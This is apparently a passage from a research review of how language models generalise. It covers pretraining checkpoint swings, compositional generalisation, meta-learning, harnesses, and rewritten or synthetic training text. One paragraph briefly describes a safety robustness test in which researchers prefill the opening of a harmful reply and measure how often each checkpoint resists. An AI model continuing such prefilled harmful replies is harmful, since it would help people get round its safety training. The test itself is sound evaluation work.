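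The tests are less uniform than the word "mode" implies. A model passes the flipped answers by following the pattern in the prompt, but it passes the successive answers by ignoring the pattern there. Relying more on the prompt could therefore raise one score and lower the other. Even within a test, results on different datasets often moved independently, so OLMo3 was not switching as a whole between shallow and general processing. On the flipped answers, the correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and near zero between sentiment and topic classification.

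### Choosing checkpoints and training text

Wen and colleagues tested whether the swings still matter after post-training. They chose two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. After they trained both on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

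They also post-trained both checkpoints on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety. They then attacked each model by writing the opening words of a harmful reply and letting the model continue. The earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also generalised better than the other checkpoints they tried, including the final one from pretraining. More pretraining had improved the model's performance on material like its training data but not its ability to generalise to new tasks.

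The researchers chose these two checkpoints for their contrast, so the typical difference between neighbouring checkpoints is probably smaller. But the tests used for that choice contained no graduate-level science or attacks, which makes it more likely that the tests measure something general.

In a final experiment, they tried to control the swings by choosing the training text. They identified which pretraining data in the original run had strengthened generalisation on the successive answers and which had strengthened the shallow pattern. They then continued training an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint separately on each kind of text, and on a random sample for comparison. The model kept swinging when trained on the random sample. It stayed with the correct answers when trained on the text chosen for generalisation, and with the shallow pattern when trained on the text chosen for that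 pattern.

This result supports the view that developers should design training data. The experiment only selected from text the model would have read anyway, so it needed no synthetic text. However, it was small and had a single target. A model could do well on the successive answers because the chosen text trained it to rely less on number sequences, and still take the shortcut elsewhere.

### Whether generalisation stays

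Li and colleagues were very unlikely to detect what Wen and colleagues found. They kept only questions that the model continued to answer correctly, which excluded any ability that later disappeared. Their checkpoints were also about 120,000 steps apart, so a collapse lasting 40 billion tokens would probably have fallen between two of them. Their results suggest that some abilities appear late, but are very weak evidence that abilities last.

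Wen and colleagues found that OLMo3's accuracy on sentiment classification was stable throughout training when the prompt contained the correct labels. When the prompt also offered a shortcut, the model used the skill at some points in training and not at others, so the results don't show that it kept losing skills. Small networks can behave similarly, since they can contain both a lookup table and a rule. Varma and colleagues found that accuracy changes sharply with the relative strength of the two, so a modest shift in the balance might take a model from 81% to 0%.

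A model probably keeps common skills once it has learned them, but whether it uses them instead of shortcuts can change during training. Giving the checkpoint that scored 0% the same sums, with the earlier answers in random order, would test this directly. If it got them right, it could still subtract and had only followed the wrong pattern.

It is also unclear what developers could monitor to catch such lapses. Li and colleagues linked generalisation to simpler, more widely shared processing. OLMo3 has no experts, so Wen and colleagues could not check the paths through them, but they tried several other measures of how complex a model's internal activity is. Even at the best layer, the average correlations with generalisation were only 0.35 to 0.56, and a random measure reached 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalised well had simple activity, while others had complex activity. The pretraining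 loss did not reveal the lapses either, because it looked stable while the model moved back and forth between the two kinds of answer.

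## Whether more data yields new combinations of known concepts

A model that can use every concept in its data still has to combine them, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any corpus. For example, simple pictures with ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions contain 30 concepts but allow 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and adding ten sizes would make 10,000. If a model had to see every combination in training, no realistic amount of data would be enough.

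It could manage with far fewer if each attribute made its own independent contribution. A network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. Suppose this is a simple sum:

representation = colour part + shape part + position part

Start with a red circle in position 1. Add nine pictures that change only its colour, nine that change only its shape and nine that change only its position, which makes 28 in all. The representation of a blue star in position 7 then follows from four of them:

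blue star in 7 = blue circle in 1 + red star in 1 + red circle in 7 − 2 × red circle in 1

All 972 missing combinations follow in the same way. The rectangle trick for the addition table is the same calculation with two attributes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives the general count, which is that 1 + k(n − 1) well-chosen examples can be enough for all nᵏ combinations of k attributes with n values each. Adding size as a fourth attribute with ten values would therefore raise the number of examples from 28 to only 37.

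Not everything combines by addition. A cat on a person and a person on a cat have the same parts, so a plain sum couldn't tell them apart. Even where a sum would work, a network could fit the 28 pictures by memorising them. The important questions are whether ordinary training finds the additive form and how much data it needs.

### More pictures or more combinations

Web data leaves out most combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) report in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appear rarely or never even in LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images. To control the training data, they trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, from scratch on sets of mostly artificial pictures to identify two attributes of each picture, such as its colour and shape. They varied the number of pictures, the number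 of values each attribute could take, and the share of combinations that appeared in training, then tested the network on the remaining combinations. They chose the best version of each network by its test results, so the reported figures overstate how well the networks perform.

In a basic setting, each attribute had three values and the training pictures covered six of the nine combinations. The networks were almost perfect on those six. On the other three, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training. In each set of pictures, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%.

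Even with four times as many pictures, accuracy on unseen combinations still fell by 60% to 80%. But this was a harsh test, because the training pictures covered only three of the nine combinations. Every colour came with exactly one shape, so a network could name the colour by looking only at the shape, and no number of such pictures would reveal the mistake. The result shows that extra pictures can't make up for a lack of variety when each colour appears with only one shape, but it is weak evidence about how much they help when the pairings vary.

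Covering more combinations did help:

| Share of combinations in training | What the network learned | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | Misleading cues | About the same as guessing |
| 25% to 75% | Both attributes, in a partly additive form | 60% to 80% |
| More than 75% | Both attributes, in a strongly additive form | Above 90% on most sets of pictures |

Accuracy also rose when the attributes had more values and the number of pictures stayed the same. However, training left out only one combination per value, so the share of combinations included also rose, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) better separates the effect of having more values from the effect of training on a larger share of combinations. A robot learned to act on commands made of a verb,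 an adjective and a noun, and always trained on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not practised when there were 16 or 17 words to combine, but on only 29% when there were 11. A larger vocabulary also meant more commands in training, so the number of distinct combinations in training may matter more than the share of possible combinations they cover.

Three-quarters of the combinations is a far larger share than 28 out of 1,000. Uselis and colleagues proved that a network needs the extra combinations to find the additive form. If its representations are already exactly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent of each other, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly. With two attributes of ten values each, that is 20 combinations out of 100.

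Pretraining once on a huge dataset might meet that requirement for every later task. To check, the researchers took existing models, including CLIP and DINOv2 (which learns from images without captions), and estimated each value's part from just two combinations. In every set of pictures, the best model identified at least one attribute more than 90% of the time in combinations left out of that estimate. CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 at shapes, but no model was perfect on everything.

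The 2026 paper by Uselis and colleagues measured how additive such models are. Sums of separate parts explained roughly 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in their representations, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The more additive a model was, the better it handled unseen combinations. The paper also proves, for attributes with two values, that if simple classifiers must work on every combination and give the same predictions whichever suitable subset they were trained on, the representation has to be additive. The parts for different attributes also have to be at right angles, so that changing the colour doesn't affect how the shape is read.

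### New sentence structures

Language tasks are a better test of whether more data helps, because the training data can have some variety without including the combinations being tested. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) uses COGS, a test in which a small model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The model trains on sentences where phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate," and is tested on sentences where such phrases are subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

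The model got about 2% of these sentences right. Moisio and colleagues then added 60% more training sentences by swapping words in existing ones, and accuracy stayed at about 2%. Adding other kinds of noun phrase helped. In a preliminary experiment with the original version of COGS, they included phrases such as "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects, and accuracy rose from zero to 32%, though it varied a lot between runs. When those phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%.

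A likely reason is that a model has to learn that all noun phrases are interchangeable. If several kinds appear as both subjects and objects, it can infer that another kind will too. A thousand more sentences about cakes on plates don't provide that evidence. The models were small and trained from scratch, so the results explain the effect of variety but not how large models perform. Web pretraining data will include many sentences with phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects.

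### When scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of artificial tasks from interchangeable modules. Each module is a table of numbers, and each task adds a few of these tables together to make a small network. An ordinary network receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the small network's output. They trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

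Performance on new combinations improved with more training tasks until it was nearly perfect. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough data, larger networks also did better, despite having more capacity to memorise. The way the researchers described a task made little difference. Even when they only gave examples, a large enough network could usually infer which modules the task contained.

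Redhardt and colleagues explain this by comparing the network capacity needed to memorise the combinations with the capacity needed to implement a rule. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of ways to choose three of them from 560 to 4,960. But they proved that a network can handle every combination, to any required accuracy, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The advantage of a rule over memorising therefore grows with the size of the family. Varma and colleagues explain grokking in a similar way. The proof shows that an efficient network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

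Success also depended on which combinations of modules were in the training data. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. If five modules never appear alongside the rest, several different rules fit the training data equally well, so the network may learn the wrong one. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few very rare ones lowered performance, much as rare concepts are harder to learn.

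The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mean different things by "more data". Uselis and colleagues added pictures of the same combinations, while Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. Both found that broader coverage helps, and neither found that repeating familiar combinations is enough. In both studies, successful networks represented the individual concepts in a form that a linear calculation could recover.

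The studies differ on how much coverage a network needs. The image networks had to train on most of the grid, whereas Redhardt and colleagues held out 99% or more of the tasks in some experiments and still found that generalisation improved as the family of tasks grew. This may be partly because 75% of a ten-by-ten grid is only 75 combinations, while 1% of a million tasks is 10,000. The kinds of task also differ, so this comparison can't settle how much coverage a network needs.

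Other work suggests that coverage can be expensive. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studied tasks with two steps, in which a model must learn that different inputs to the first step are interchangeable because they lead to the same results. If it needs k pieces of evidence for that, the number of training examples N has to grow with the number of tokens n roughly as

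N ∝ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

For k = 2, doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples. The paper concludes that this requirement depends mainly on the data and that a larger model does little to reduce it. An older study of questions about a database, *-CFQ* (2020), similarly found that more training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but these combinations remained difficult at every training set size.

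A larger web corpus contains both more repetition and more new combinations, so we can't infer directly from these results what scaling the corpus will do. Common combinations probably account for much of the growth. Developers could add the missing combinations, but they would have to know what the underlying concepts are. Redhardt and colleagues knew because they had built the tasks, and they point out that for real data these concepts are mostly unknown.

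They did find one sign that their results carry over to larger models. They asked four image generators for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose separate elements could be read from the generators' internal activity. This is only a correlation, and scenes that are hard to draw for other reasons might also have elements that are harder to read from that activity.

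### Practising combination itself

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain why anyone who understands a sentence such as "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", because a network could learn one and not the other. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to answer them by training a network specifically to combine known concepts in new ways.

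They used an invented language in which some words stand for coloured circles and others repeat or reorder the circles. In one version, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

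A network trained only on this language could memorise what each word does, so Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 small tasks, each with its own random grammar. In each task, the network read up to 14 examples and had to interpret new phrases in the same language. Because word meanings changed between tasks, it had to learn to work out a grammar from examples and apply it. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn new tasks. The network had only about 1.4 million weights and relied entirely on in-context learning during the test.

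Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The network got 82.4% right when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. They had built in some of this resemblance by mixing typical human errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them. When the best network always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

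The method also worked on SCAN, a standard test in which a model turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data shows "jump" only on its own, and the test asks for combinations such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary network got 99.27% of these wrong, while one trained with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. But the method failed on every SCAN item that required a longer output than those in training, and on every new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new task resembles the tasks in training, even if its individual questions are new.

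Later tests suggest the resemblance has to be close. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, gave 100 random phrases, built from the original test's rules, to the network that had made no mistakes. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16% when that colour was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference.

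The network had trained only on rules that produce between two and eight circles. It could learn a new word meaning "repeat five times" but not one meaning "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produce four circles, it could not reliably fill that gap either. They didn't test people on the new phrases, so we can't be sure that people would do better on all of them, but an adult who understands "three times" and "five times" would very likely understand "four times" too.

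So practice at combining teaches a real skill, but apparently what was practised limits how far that skill extends. As with the coloured shapes, the network needed variety, but here it needed variety in the *rules* it practised, and it failed on kinds of rules that the practice didn't cover.

### From small networks to language models

Lake and Baroni suggested that developers could alternate ordinary next-word prediction with tasks that keep introducing new words. Later researchers have mostly used the method on narrower problems. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) fine-tuned small language models on many sets of statements, and the models had to pick the premises needed for a conclusion from each set. This improved their generalisation more than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the small models outperformed the much larger models of the time on the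 same task.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures instead of words. In its puzzles, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each trigger a change, such as a rotation or a shift to the right. A model sees examples of single changes and pairs of changes, then has to apply all three changes at once. For comparison, the researchers also ran an easier version that showed three examples of the full combination.

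| Model | Full combination shown | Only single changes and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, at its low reasoning setting | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| An 8-billion-weight model tuned for similar puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same model, trained further on each puzzle's examples | Not tested | 78.2% |
| A network with 5.7 million weights, trained by meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

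The small network had practised on about 83,000 puzzles of this type, though not with the combinations in the test, while the general-purpose models had no such practice. The comparison is therefore better evidence that practice helps than that language models have a lasting weakness, and the general-purpose models are now well out of date. A little training on each puzzle's simpler examples raised the 8-billion-weight model's score from 0.7% to 78.2%, which also suggests that practice helps.

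The small network was also better at extending combinations than at building them from single changes. Its accuracy averaged 86.7% over four versions of the test, but fell to 21.0% when the examples included single changes but no pairs.

### Current models and familiar tests

Leading models now largely pass SCAN, but *ORDER* (2026) attributes this to SCAN's rules appearing in pretraining text. If that is right, passing is weak evidence that a model can combine known concepts in new ways. *ORDER* therefore invents a world with its own physics, in which 25 basic features, such as colours, textures and spatial relations, combine into 2,025 configurations. The features look familiar, but the rules for how objects interact appear in no training data.

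Another objection is that the older tests, such as SCAN, are too easy because each command states which actions to combine, so the model only has to carry it out. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) proposes puzzles that give only a goal, so the model has to find the actions that reach it. That task is closer to what people want from a model, and to what the 2026 models did when they solved open mathematics problems.

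In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) think models are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, and propose moving some of the work outside the network and into a harness. A harness is the software that controls what text a model sees and which tools it can use. Most harnesses keep adding to one long record of the task, which becomes less and less like the training data. Theirs keeps the long text in a file. The model writes a program that splits the task into pieces and calls a copy of the model on each one, so every call receives a short and familiar problem.

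They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, with and without this harness, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In one case, it practised searching texts of up to 64,000 tokens and was then tested on texts of 2 to 4 million. Without the harness, the model often did better in training than with it, but improved much less on the long tasks. With the harness, performance on long tasks closely followed performance on short ones. The skill also transferred between subjects, for example from comparing writing styles to finding similar mathematics problems.

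The harness also let Zhang and colleagues design training data for individual calls. They generated easier, synthetic tasks that imitated the inputs to those calls and trained Qwen3.8-27B on them. In the same harness, the model's results on eight difficult benchmarks improved by 26.9% on average, and it used about half as many tokens.

A failure on a long problem is therefore weak evidence that pretraining did not teach the model a concept. The results are weaker evidence about the strongest models, because the controlled comparisons used a fairly small model from 2025. GPT-6 Astra was included only as a reference point, and was run only with the harness.

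## Whether rewritten and recombined text improves generalisation

In the experiments with invented facts, models could use a fact more flexibly when their training text stated it in several wordings or spelled out what followed from it. Developers would like to do the same with real documents, where nobody has a list of the facts. They have mostly tried using a model to rewrite each document or to write about how the contents of documents are connected.

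Models trained on rewritten or recombined text usually score higher, but the reason is often unclear. The new text may help a model use the information in the original documents. But the model that wrote it may have added information from its own training, and the text may resemble the test or contain some of its questions.

### Writing about how things are connected

Yang and colleagues wanted to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, ranging from science fiction to journalism. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first reads a document and lists the people, places, ideas and other important things in it. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related.

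The original articles came to 1.3 million tokens, and GPT-4 turned them into 455 million. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text, with some ordinary web text mixed in. They then asked it 4,609 questions about the articles, each with four possible answers.

| Further training of Llama 3 8B | Passages from the articles in the prompt? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 39.5% |
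| The original articles | No | Below 39.5% |
| EntiGraph text | No | 56.2% |
| None | Yes | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph text | Yes | 62.6% |

Each doubling of the amount of EntiGraph text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Plain paraphrases of the articles, written with three fixed prompts, improved accuracy much more slowly. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, so they didn't test whether more would have raised accuracy further.

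A paraphrase only restates a passage, and a model soon runs out of useful ways to do that. There are many more possible ways to connect items, since a list of 30 contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Yang and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model of learning, in which a network memorises the links it reads but never works out new ones. Suppose a story says that Mara owns a ship and, much later, that the ship is carrying a stolen map. A network trained on the story learns both links, but not the one between Mara and the map. When GPT-4 has to write about Mara and the map, it follows the chain and states the missing link, which the network can then memorise too. After t synthetic texts,

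share of links known ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t]

where p is the share of links that the source states, C is the further share that follows from it, a_k is the chance that one more text covers a particular link of type k, and μ(k) is the proportion of missing links of that type. If a link has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in each text, 100 texts will cover it 63% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they will cover it only 10% of the time. A mixture of easy and hard links gives fast growth at first, then a long stretch in which each doubling helps about equally, and finally a plateau.

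This formula closely fits the measured accuracy, even though it assumes that the trained network only stores what GPT-4 has inferred, a possibility that also cast doubt on Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. The rise in accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the network generalised. The fit doesn't prove that it failed to generalise, because many other formulas could produce a similar curve.

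The model showed some sign of doing more than storing facts. After instruction tuning, it could compare the journalist David Plotz's comments on American dentistry with his comments on the film *Fight Club*, although no synthetic text had covered two articles together. When it wrote longer summaries, it made only a few more false claims, while a model trained on the original articles made many more. The comparison of Plotz's articles is a single example, but it is closer to a test of generalisation than the multiple-choice score.

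The method has also helped with text other than stories and journalism. In *Continually self-improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Yang (2026) applied the method to 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses. Accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%.

### Writing one document from another

EntiGraph's main results depended on GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one it taught. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* describes a method that needs no stronger teacher:

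1. Software converts each document in the corpus into an embedding and pairs documents with similar meanings.
2. A model that has already trained on the corpus learns to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. This model writes new documents based on ones from the corpus, and developers train another model from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

The writing model gets no instructions on how to use its source. Given a forum post about good coffeehouses in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and coffee beans, and another piece comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* gives other examples, such as a forum question about removing blocks in the game Minecraft, generated from a tutorial on modifying them.

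The researchers think this teaches a model to recognise the concept behind a document. To predict a document d₂ from a related document d₁, a model has to do something like this:

P(d₂ | d₁) = sum over concepts c of P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

The model has to infer which concept d₁ is about and then predict what else someone might write about it. The evidence for this attractive explanation is weak. The researchers asked another model to name the concept that each synthetic document shared with its source, but a model can find something in common between almost any two texts on the same topic.

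The test of the method itself is stronger. Each model had a fixed supply of real text and a fixed number of training tokens. One model repeated its real text 20 times, and another trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text. A third had far more real text, to show how much improvement was possible.

| Weights and training tokens | Average accuracy with repeated text | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Synthetic gain as a share of the real one |
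|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, 200 billion | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points | 42% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points | 49% |
| 6 billion, 1 trillion | 58.29% | 1.32 points | 2.26 points | 58% |

The researchers summarise this as up to 60% of the improvement from having 20 times as much unique data. In the trillion-token runs, they had only about ten times as much unique data, because their collection ran out at 482 billion tokens. This probably matters little, because repeating text twice made almost no difference in a smaller comparison.

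The gain is also small in absolute terms, and some of it may be noise, because on one set of science questions the 6-billion-weight model gained more from synthetic text than from the extra real text, which was supposed to be the upper limit. Prediction of web text improved less. In the trillion-token runs, synthetic text provided about a sixth of the possible reduction in perplexity for the smaller model and under a third for the larger one. The comparison also leaves out the computing power needed to write the synthetic text.

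The method worked even though the synthetic documents contained errors. In the smallest run, 15.1% of them had factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents. With the 6-billion-weight model, the synthetic share fell to 6.5%.

### Recombining, rewriting and selecting web text

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that combines ideas from different documents more deliberately. It extracts concepts from many documents, uses a graph to choose random combinations, and generates new text that draws on the original documents. For example, such a system might use a page about probability and another about triangles to produce a problem about a random point inside a triangle.

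In mathematics, models of various sizes improved along a predictable curve as they trained on more of this synthetic text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that the curve levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and that larger models needed fewer tokens. They note that a model with 123 billion weights wrote the text, while the models trained on it had only 1 to 8 billion. The improvement could therefore come from the new combinations of concepts, from the larger model's knowledge of mathematics, or from both.

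DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, has tested rewriting on a broader range of tasks. DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, describes BeyondWeb, a method that takes good web pages and rewrites them, for instance as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher. The company compared it with RedPajama, a lightly filtered collection of web text, and with Nemotron-Synth, a set of rewritten pages from Nvidia. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks:

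| Weights and training tokens | RedPajama | With Nemotron-Synth | With BeyondWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 1 trillion | 50.7% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion, 180 billion | 53.5% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion, 180 billion | 56.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

When trained on BeyondWeb, the largest model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match its final score from training on RedPajama, which is 7.7 times as fast. It matched its final score from Nemotron-Synth 2.7 times as fast. These figures count only training tokens, so they too leave out the compute used for rewriting.

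DatologyAI also varied parts of the process and found that good source pages helped but weren't enough to produce the best text. Using several styles of rewriting mattered more in long training runs, where a single style stopped helping. When real text was scarce, having a model continue existing web pages was little better than repeating them, while text written to fill gaps in the web did much better. These results support the view that synthetic text has to add something the corpus lacks, although the company has a commercial interest in showing that good synthetic data is hard to make.

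BeyondWeb started from better pages than RedPajama, so part of its lead probably came from page selection. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give some idea of how much models gain from better data in general. They took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of design and text.

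At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, newer data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent. The data improvements include larger web crawls, better extraction of text from pages and better filtering. Patel and Han did not study whether synthetic data can extend a corpus, so their result supports careful curation but not rewriting specifically.

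They also warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad pages, but a large one may be able to learn from nearly everything, and strict filtering would force it to repeat the pages that were left. Experiments on small models also can't measure whether a change makes larger training runs possible, as some of the most important advances in model design did. Their tests were ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Some of the newer collections use filters trained to predict which pages will improve a model's performance, and these filters may favour pages that resemble tests.

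### How much of the text should be synthetic

Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text works best when mixed with web text. Models trained on rewritten text alone learned no faster than models trained on web pages, but models trained on one part rewritten text and two parts web text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast in the longer runs. The best share of pages rewritten in clear, encyclopedia-like prose was consistently about 30%. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about half in small runs to about 30% in larger ones. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs. The web text was unfiltered, which left plenty for rewriting to improve.

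Roberts and colleagues also counted the cost of rewriting. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, of which a share R is rewritten by a model with M weights, they estimate

arithmetic operations ≈ 6ND + 4MRD

The first term is the compute used for training, and the second is the compute used to read the original pages and write the new ones. Suppose a rewriter with 1.7 billion weights supplies 32% of the text. Rewriting would take more than three times as much compute as training for a model with 100 million weights, but would add less than 2% for a model with 22 billion.

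To predict the best share, they fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + repetition penalty

The first two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. E(R) is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, and it depends on the share of rewritten text. The last term applies when a model trains on the same real text more than once. According to the formula, the best share was below 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²², partly because rewriting takes a smaller fraction of the computation at larger scales. The researchers then used 10²² operations to train each of four models with 22 billion weights, on 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The model trained on 32% predicted varied text best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast.

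Other forecasts are less favourable to synthetic text in large models. Kang and colleagues predicted that larger models would tolerate less of it if the total amount of text stayed the same, and the K2 team expected its web-heavy mix to perform best at full size. Roberts and colleagues also cite a projection that paraphrases would not help models with more than 7 billion weights. Their 22-billion-weight model is a counterexample, but its web text came from a single collection of educational pages, and rewriting helped less with a different collection.

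Synthetic text is most useful when real text runs out. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues limited models to 5 billion tokens of real text. For a model with 3 billion weights, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71% as computing power increased from enough for three passes through the real text to enough for 24.

### Model collapse

If developers keep training models on text from earlier models, rare information could gradually disappear. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in exactly one document of a large corpus, and a model that imitates the corpus perfectly writes a new corpus of the same size. By chance, the new corpus will lack the fact about 37% of the time. If each later model trains only on the previous model's text, the fact will be gone after ten rounds about 84% of the time, and later models cannot recover it.

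If every model also trains on the original documents, the fact is never lost from the data, however many rounds there are. Models may still not learn it, because its share of the mixture shrinks as synthetic text accumulates. Gu and colleagues found that small models learn almost nothing about facts below a certain frequency.

Experiments by Kang and colleagues showed no collapse from training on rewritten web pages. They projected that mixtures of web and rewritten text would eventually reach a lower loss than web text alone. Only the harm from generated textbooks fitted what theories of collapse predict. Their experiments were much larger than the work they cite by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which as little as 1% synthetic text could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories.

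The difference may arise because a rewriting model has the original page in its prompt, so it can keep the page's rare facts. A model that writes a textbook chapter from a few keywords has to rely on what it already assigns high probability. However, Kang and colleagues studied only one round of training on synthetic text, so their results are weak evidence about what happens after many rounds.

### What the writing model adds

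When GPT-4 writes the training text, a smaller model may improve because it learns what GPT-4 already knew. Yang tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B write EntiGraph text for Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size. Accuracy on the articles was lower than with GPT-4's text, but adding more text raised it at the same rate. With 334 million tokens of the Llama-written text, Llama 3 8B scored higher than the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without seeing the articles.

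So most of the improvement probably came from the articles rather than GPT-4's knowledge. GPT-4 still helped, perhaps because it read the articles more accurately. The researchers checked 150 sentences that GPT-4 wrote. About half were interpretations, and the articles supported 94% of the factual ones.

Larger models do not always write much better training text, which suggests that knowledge from the writing model is not the main benefit. Kang and colleagues found that text from a model with 8 billion weights was better than text from one with 3 billion. But a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedia-like prose was consistently worse. DatologyAI found little benefit from rewriters with more than 3 billion weights, and a rewriter's own quality did not predict how useful its text would be.

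The large model that Roberts and colleagues trained provides evidence on both sides. It predicted text better than its rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of 16 sources, although it had used only about a tenth as much training computation. Here are four of the sources, with loss measured in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| Source | Trained on web text only | Trained with 32% rewritten text | The rewriter |
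|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Posts from the social network Gab | 1.719 | 1.579 | 1.587 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |

The model trained only on web text had already beaten the rewriter, SmolLM2, on six sources, so rewriting accounts for only four of the ten wins. Code accounts for about a third of the average improvement. SmolLM2 had trained on large amounts of code, while the web pages contained little, so much of what the large model learned about code probably came from SmolLM2. The improvement was tiny on Wikipedia, where SmolLM2 had less knowledge to add.

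The experiment with 5 billion tokens of real text controls for this much better. For each model, Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text. They taught it to follow rewriting instructions using 1,000 documents (only 7 million tokens) that a stronger model had rewritten. At every size they tested, the best models trained with rewritten text did better than the best trained on real text alone. Together with *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, this is the strongest evidence that synthetic text can help without adding much outside knowledge.

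But both studies compared synthetic text with repeated text, and too much repetition is harmful. In the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, models trained only on real text began to do worse on new text after about three passes over the training data. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model fewer word-for-word repeats to memorise, whether or not the new wording makes the concepts clearer. Either way, the model predicts new text better, which is a modest form of generalisation.

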